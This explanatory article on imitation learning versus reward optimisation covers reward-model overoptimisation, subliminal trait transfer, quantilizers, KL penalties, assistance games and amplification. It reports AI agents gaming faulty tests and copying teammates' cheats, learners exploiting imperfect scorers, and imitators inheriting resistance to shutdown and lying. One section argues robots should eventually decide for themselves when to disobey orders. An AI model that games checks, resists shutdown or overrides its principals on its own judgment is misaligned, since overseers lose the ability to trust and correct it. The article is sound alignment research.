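Developers who want a machine to make discoveries therefore have a reason to add another kind of learning, and Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover the resulting system. For example, a system that imitates a careful driver obeys the speed limit because the driver did. If it then practises with a reward for arriving early, it will probably learn to speed.

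*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The systems people use are therefore not imitators, though their base models are. Cohen and Hutter consider advanced systems that plan over the long term dangerous, and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators.

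### What else comes with human behaviour

Even accurate imitation can produce behaviour that designers don't want. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI that imitates people picks up their self-preservation and willingness to deceive. A person who learned of a plan to kill them would resist, and would lie if that helped. An imitator that learns its operators are about to shut it down might do the same. More accurate imitation wouldn't prevent this, because a person in its place might also resist and lie.

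Cohen and Hutter's conclusion can still hold despite this objection, because people who want to live don't usually want everyone else to die. But the objection means a system could pose no risk of extinction and still be hard to switch off. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that the danger comes from combining human-like drives with superhuman capabilities. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case faithful copies of them wouldn't be either.

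### Traits hidden in number sequences

A learner can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the examples. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

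This probably happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that raising the probability of the word "owl" in one model also raised the probability of "087". A teacher that loves owls would then produce certain numbers slightly more often than usual, and a student that learns to favour those numbers may come to favour owls too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) supports this account. When researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in small models.

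According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can acquire a related trait even more strongly than the teacher's own trait. Checking the student only for traits designers know about could therefore miss others.

The effect is fragile, however. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Without the standard opening instructions that the student had seen during training, the share was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. But they could examine only openly available models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains them for customers.

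Subliminal learning also seems to need a teacher and a student that are closely related. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same weights, because otherwise the student's network would not connect the same numbers to the same preferences. A person and a neural network share no weights, so this mechanism can't pass on a human writer's hidden traits. Subliminal learning is a bigger concern when developers train one model on the output of another, as in distillation. The two models may not always need to be closely related, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary text carried a trait between models of different designs.

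### Many copies at once

The argument that people are safe to imitate relies on experience with people who think at ordinary speed and act alone or in groups of ordinary size. A copy that thought 100 times as fast as its original would do a century of thinking in a year, and ten thousand of these copies would do a million years' worth. Rare failings would also become common. If a person would accept a certain bribe one time in a thousand, an employer might reasonably ignore the risk. If ten thousand copies were each offered that bribe, about ten would accept it, and if they all reasoned identically, they might all accept it at once.

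Nobody has tested fast copies of a person, but experiments with language models show that a group can behave very differently from a single member acting alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test each. Correct code failed this test, and the only way to pass was to write code that exploited it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed.

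When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. These agents all ran on the same OpenAI model, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped a good deal, but much less once a cheat had been recorded as accepted.

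Vaid had expected acceptance to matter because language models learn from human text, and people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. If that is the cause, the agents acquired their conformity through imitation. The record may also have helped the agents cheat by showing them code that passed. But permission seems to account for much of the effect. Of 68 agents working alone with no cheat to copy, 30 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents in teams who also had no cheat to copy and were not told this, 4 cheated.

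The agents copied what they saw in the record without any further training, so this is imitation in a looser sense than behavioural cloning. Their training before the experiment had also included more than imitation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the tests, so those tests provide little evidence about how often cheating would start by itself. Not every model copied the cheating. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why.

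## What are the risks of outdoing the teacher at an inferred goal, and what limits them?

A learner that pursues an inferred goal can beat its demonstrator only by doing something the demonstrator didn't do, and in those cases it has the least evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

Suppose the 20-minute road runs past a primary school just as the children arrive. The commuter has never driven it, so no recording shows how they would weigh saving ten minutes against the risk to a child crossing the road. A learner whose inferred goal includes only travel time and bread will choose this road every morning. A copier has learned just as little about schools, but it stays on the 30-minute road, where that gap does no harm.

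Searching harder makes such errors more likely to matter. A learner that compares a million plans picks the one with the highest estimated reward, which may be an excellent plan or one whose reward is greatly overestimated. The Q*bert program found a loophole in the game's scoring while searching for points much more thoroughly than its demonstrator had.

The demonstrator may not catch the error either. For example, a commuter who reads during the drive won't notice how fast the car passed the school.

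### Better scores, worse results

Engineers had often seen learners do worse by optimising a learned reward too hard, but few had measured the effect, because human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model's answers against the smaller models' scores.

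It did this either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the learner had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

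$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods. For illustration, take best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The true score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

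Random errors in the learned reward can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Half of any apparent gain is then real, so further optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the learner's answers move away from the kind the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

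Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher score but peaked at almost the same distance, although the researchers tried only two sizes. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into $k$ rounds and collecting new comparisons each time as the learner changes should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final true score.

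The experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, because it treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More comparisons from the same judges would not have corrected this behaviour.

The rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for response length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

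### How often agents exploit their tests

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stated or learned reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured it in language-model agents that use software tools. The rate at which agents exploited flaws in the tasks ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to change a task's constraints when they couldn't satisfy them. The two Claude models completed 86% and 88% of the tasks without exploiting flaws, more than several models that did exploit them.

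*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1-Zero, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. R1-Zero received reinforcement learning on top of the same family's text-prediction training, so the difference suggests that this training made it search more for exploits. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because it comes from one pair of models and one test.

A low rate of exploiting loopholes on one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Rates varied widely even among games with the same type of loophole, partly because some loopholes were harder to find.

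Reward models can favor bad answers that exploit their weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the model. On average, they ranked the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. When the bad answer simply left out expressions of uncertainty, one model ranked the good answer higher only 21% of the time. A learner trained against that model would be rewarded for sounding certain when it should not. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack.

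### Drawing from the best human-like actions

Optimising less can limit the damage. Jessica Taylor proposed a *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions a person might take by estimated reward and draws one at random from the best fraction $q$. It is a pure imitator when $q = 1$, and as $q$ approaches zero it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that a person might conceivably take.

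Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the person takes action $a$. Keeping only the best fraction $q$ and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one can multiply each of them by no more than $1/q$. So for any harm that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\text{harm}]$$

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, reports that when $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of relying on the human-like distribution. If a person's plan would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer's plan will do so at most one time in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1%. An ordinary optimiser has no such limit, and if the highest-scoring plan is disastrous, it will choose that plan every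 time.

The designers need a safe distribution $D$ and a task that people sometimes do well, but they don't need to know which plans are harmful, or why. If only one human-like plan in a million would solve the problem, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of around one in a million to find it reliably, and the guarantee then allows a million times the human level of harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous about as fast as it becomes more powerful. It also objects to the amount of computation, since finding the best of a million plans means generating about a million. A commenter replied that the fair comparison is with an unrestricted optimiser, which a quantilizer is meant to replace.

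Best-of-$n$ is close to a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$, because it can't choose any answer more than $n$ times as often as the original model would write it. Its true score still fell when $n$ was large, so limiting how much more often a learner takes each harmful action doesn't ensure that a smaller $q$ gives better results.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose a harmful plan needs three unusual steps, and the learner quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.01$. Each step can become 100 times as likely, so the whole plan can become a million times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, another forum post, extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows how to compute the resulting policy efficiently, but it assumes that costs are independent.

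Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee can also fail when people's actions have large benefits that the stated reward leaves out. For example, a person might take an action with a hidden benefit of 1,000 points once in 1,000 decisions, and an action with a hidden cost of 1,000 points equally often, so that the two cancel on average. If only the costly action scores in the top 1%, a quantilizer that samples from that 1% will take it once in ten decisions and never take the beneficial one, losing an average of 100 points per decision. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

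Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward until it fell over. In a pinball game, the reinforcement learner trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers, which copied only the highest-scoring human recordings, beat the reinforcement learner on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, but a network trained on a limited number of recordings only approximates a quantilizer.

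### Penalties for straying from an imitator

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. The learner maximises its reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from an imitator, as in the earlier experiments on summarising Reddit posts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does this best:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

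Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the imitator writes one answer a million times less often than another, the two become equally likely once the rarer one's reward is about $14\beta$ higher. Answers the imitator would never write remain impossible. The penalty therefore protects well against moderate errors in the reward but poorly against large ones.

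In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing a learner for moving away from its starting behavior only had the effect of stopping training earlier. Learners with and without the penalty had about the same true score when they had moved equally far from the start. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty has a deeper problem, because it measures how far the learner departs from a model of the person, not from the person. Suppose the commuter never runs a red light, but the imitator isn't certain of this and predicts a one in 1,000 chance that the commuter will run any given one. A learner that runs one red light in 1,000 then incurs no penalty, even though the commuter never runs any.

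Their main argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible description of the demonstrator and gives shorter ones more weight. One description might predict the commuter's driving well. A second might match it until the first snowfall, but say that the driver then does whatever earns the most reward. If it has never snowed, both descriptions fit every recording equally well, and the second gets less weight only because it is longer. If the added clause takes 20 extra bits, the second description has about a millionth of the first's weight.

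When it does snow, a capable learner can follow the clause. This adds at most about 20 bits (14 nats) of divergence in total, however long the learner maximises reward afterwards. A real clause would be longer than 20 bits because it would have to specify the reward and a method of searching for good plans, but its length doesn't depend on how long the learner follows it.

More recordings help very little. If the data include snow, the clause can refer to some other event that hasn't happened yet. Such events become more complicated to describe as experience accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

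They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. The learner played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The learner earned between 0 and 1 points for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the learner could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the learner learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The learner also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, because once the pattern existed, Mixtral itself predicted that it would continue. With 10 nats, the learner did this less consistently. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred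 the plain imitator's teaching to the 10-nat learner's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat learner's 89%.

A budget of 10 nats allows a behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would stay silent after a student had just written "I didn't want to bother you." The learner was probably exploiting Mixtral's uncertainty about teachers more than anything real teachers do. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

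The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives too much probability to simple behaviour, and that a learner can exploit this with little penalty. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the theory also depends on, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. The silent teacher in the experiment was unhelpful but hardly dangerous, and they say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

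They propose measuring the penalty from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator, which asks for help when its leading descriptions of the demonstrator disagree. If the true description is among the leaders, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator}) \;\ge\; \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{demonstrator})$$

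A learner that stays within its budget by the first measure therefore also stays within it by the second. When it snows, one leading description in which the commuter never speeds is enough to rule out speeding. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so they couldn't test it. If the leading descriptions disagree about everything, the learner has no permitted action and must wait for a person. They also accept that keeping a learner near human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people, and they expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

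### A learner that knows it doesn't know the goal

Quantilizers and penalties leave the learner pursuing a reward that may be wrong. The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changes what the learner is trying to do. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the numbers $\theta$ that define it. The two policies share one return:

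$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the machine's actions. The machine has to maximise a reward it can't see, so anything that reveals $\theta$ helps it.

Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the bread being worth 8 points to the commuter and being worth nothing, and stopping subtracts 5 points. Stopping then scores an average of $4 - 5 = -1$, and driving past scores 0. If the car can ask first, and the interruption subtracts half a point, it will stop only when the bread is worth 8, for an average of $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 = 1$, so asking is the best policy. A learner that replaced its uncertainty with the average value of 4 would drive past every morning without asking, because it would calculate no benefit from the answer.

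The machine also gains nothing from fooling the person, because its return depends on the true reward, not on the person's approval. But it learns about that reward only through a model of how people behave. If the model treats every habit as a preference, the machine will become confident about the wrong goal and stop asking. The designers have to choose that model themselves because of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

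Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the machine must plan for every goal the person might have and for what it might learn later. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this planning is still too slow to do while a robot is running. The paper gives an exact solution for problems where one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and a machine that learn together over many rounds. It gives efficient algorithms whose average result approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best achievable.

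### When should the machine disobey?

If a machine's estimate of what a person wants is more accurate than the person's orders, following every order wastes that information. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem with a model in which a person gives an order at each step and the robot estimates the person's reward from all the orders so far. The robot then either obeys the order or takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

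They define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it expects to earn over following the order:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{order})\big]$$

A robot's advantage is how much better it serves a person than a robot that obeys every order, so an obedient robot's advantage is zero. With a correct model of the person, the best robot's advantage is never negative, and it obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, though it learns their goals more slowly.

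All this depends on the robot having the right list of things that might matter. Suppose the car's list for the commuter includes only the minutes a trip takes, and the car can drive straight to work, stop at the bakery for five minutes or drive around for an hour. The commuter orders it to stop at the bakery. If minutes are bad, driving straight to work is best, and if minutes are good, driving around is best. Stopping at the bakery is never the best choice, so the car will not obey the order, however often the commuter repeats it, until bread is added to the list.

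In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually did better than if they had always obeyed. Designers who aren't sure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

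The robot can also check whether its list of features is complete. A robot that estimates the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward that makes the orders most probable, will obey a person's first order whenever some reward based on its list could justify it. So the robot can follow orders for a trial period and test whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its list is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders was enough for this check to help robots with missing features without making robots with a complete list do worse.

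Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now. Their simulated people made only random mistakes, so the check may not detect a list that is complete but paired with the wrong model of a person's mistakes. For example, a car that has bread on its list but treats the commuter's taste for it as a bad habit could still refuse to stop.

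### Building houses with a partner

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans the person is following. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earned a point, and each wrong one lost a point.

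A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed because nearly every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the person from building. Their algorithm adapts the method behind AlphaGo Zero. One network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

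The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Programs that only maximised reward built much faster than people. A program trained to imitate people, using 18 sessions with five people, built too slowly. It finished 71% of the house after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people, which the researchers attributed to small errors that compound.Ading planning to the imitation program raised its completion to 91%, and this combined model produced the best assistants.

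With this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's work from 245 actions to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert built about 3% and saved roughly four actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the new assistant 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when a participant broke a block in a wall that was too high, it could work out the right height and remove the other excess blocks.

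The assistant was less helpful than the human expert. It did far better than an imitator of that expert, though the imitator had very few sessions of expert help to learn from. The task also avoided the hardest part, because participants had a blueprint of the house on their screens and couldn't be wrong about what they wanted. During training, the researchers could score every block against that blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having another language model judge whether the assistant completed the user's task. The assistant could then exploit that judge's errors, as learners already do with reward models.

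### Giving the teacher helpers

The other limits hold the learner back to what a person might do or approve. *Iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed, tries to improve the teacher instead. The learner imitates a person who has helpers and more time, and the helpers are copies of the learner:

1. The person splits a hard question into easier ones.
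2. Copies of the current learner answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The learner trains to give that combined answer directly, and the process starts again with harder questions.

Suppose the first learner imitates what a person can do in an hour. A person who works for an hour with ten such helpers can use 11 hours of thought. Once the learner can imitate that team, the next person has ten helpers worth 11 hours each and can use 111 hours, and the round after that brings 1,111. Each person still works for only an hour and never has to judge an answer far beyond their ability.

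AlphaGo Zero improved similarly, by imitating the moves it chose after a search. It also learned from who won each game, whereas amplification uses no outside reward, so the learner has no score to exploit. Christiano and colleagues report that amplification efficiently learned complex behaviour in algorithmic environments.

Errors can multiply as the number of helpers grows. A team that works 1,111 hours in total relies on 1,110 helpers' answers. If each answer is right 99% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, the chance that all are right is about one in 70,000. The method therefore needs ways of splitting questions that tolerate wrong answers, such as asking several helpers the same thing. That fails when the helpers share a misconception, which is likely if they are all copies of one learner.

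The main objection is that more human thought may not be better thought. *when to use quantilization*, a forum post that welcomes such projects as a relatively safe way to imitate human reasoning, says that they can basically produce only "speed-superintelligence, rather than quality-superintelligence". A thousand hours of help is enough to check a long contract clause by clause, but it may not produce a new scientific idea if that requires one person to understand the whole subject, because each helper sees only a piece. How much this limits amplification depends on how many important problems people can split into pieces. Tests on algorithmic tasks provide little evidence about that, because programmers already know how to break those tasks into steps.
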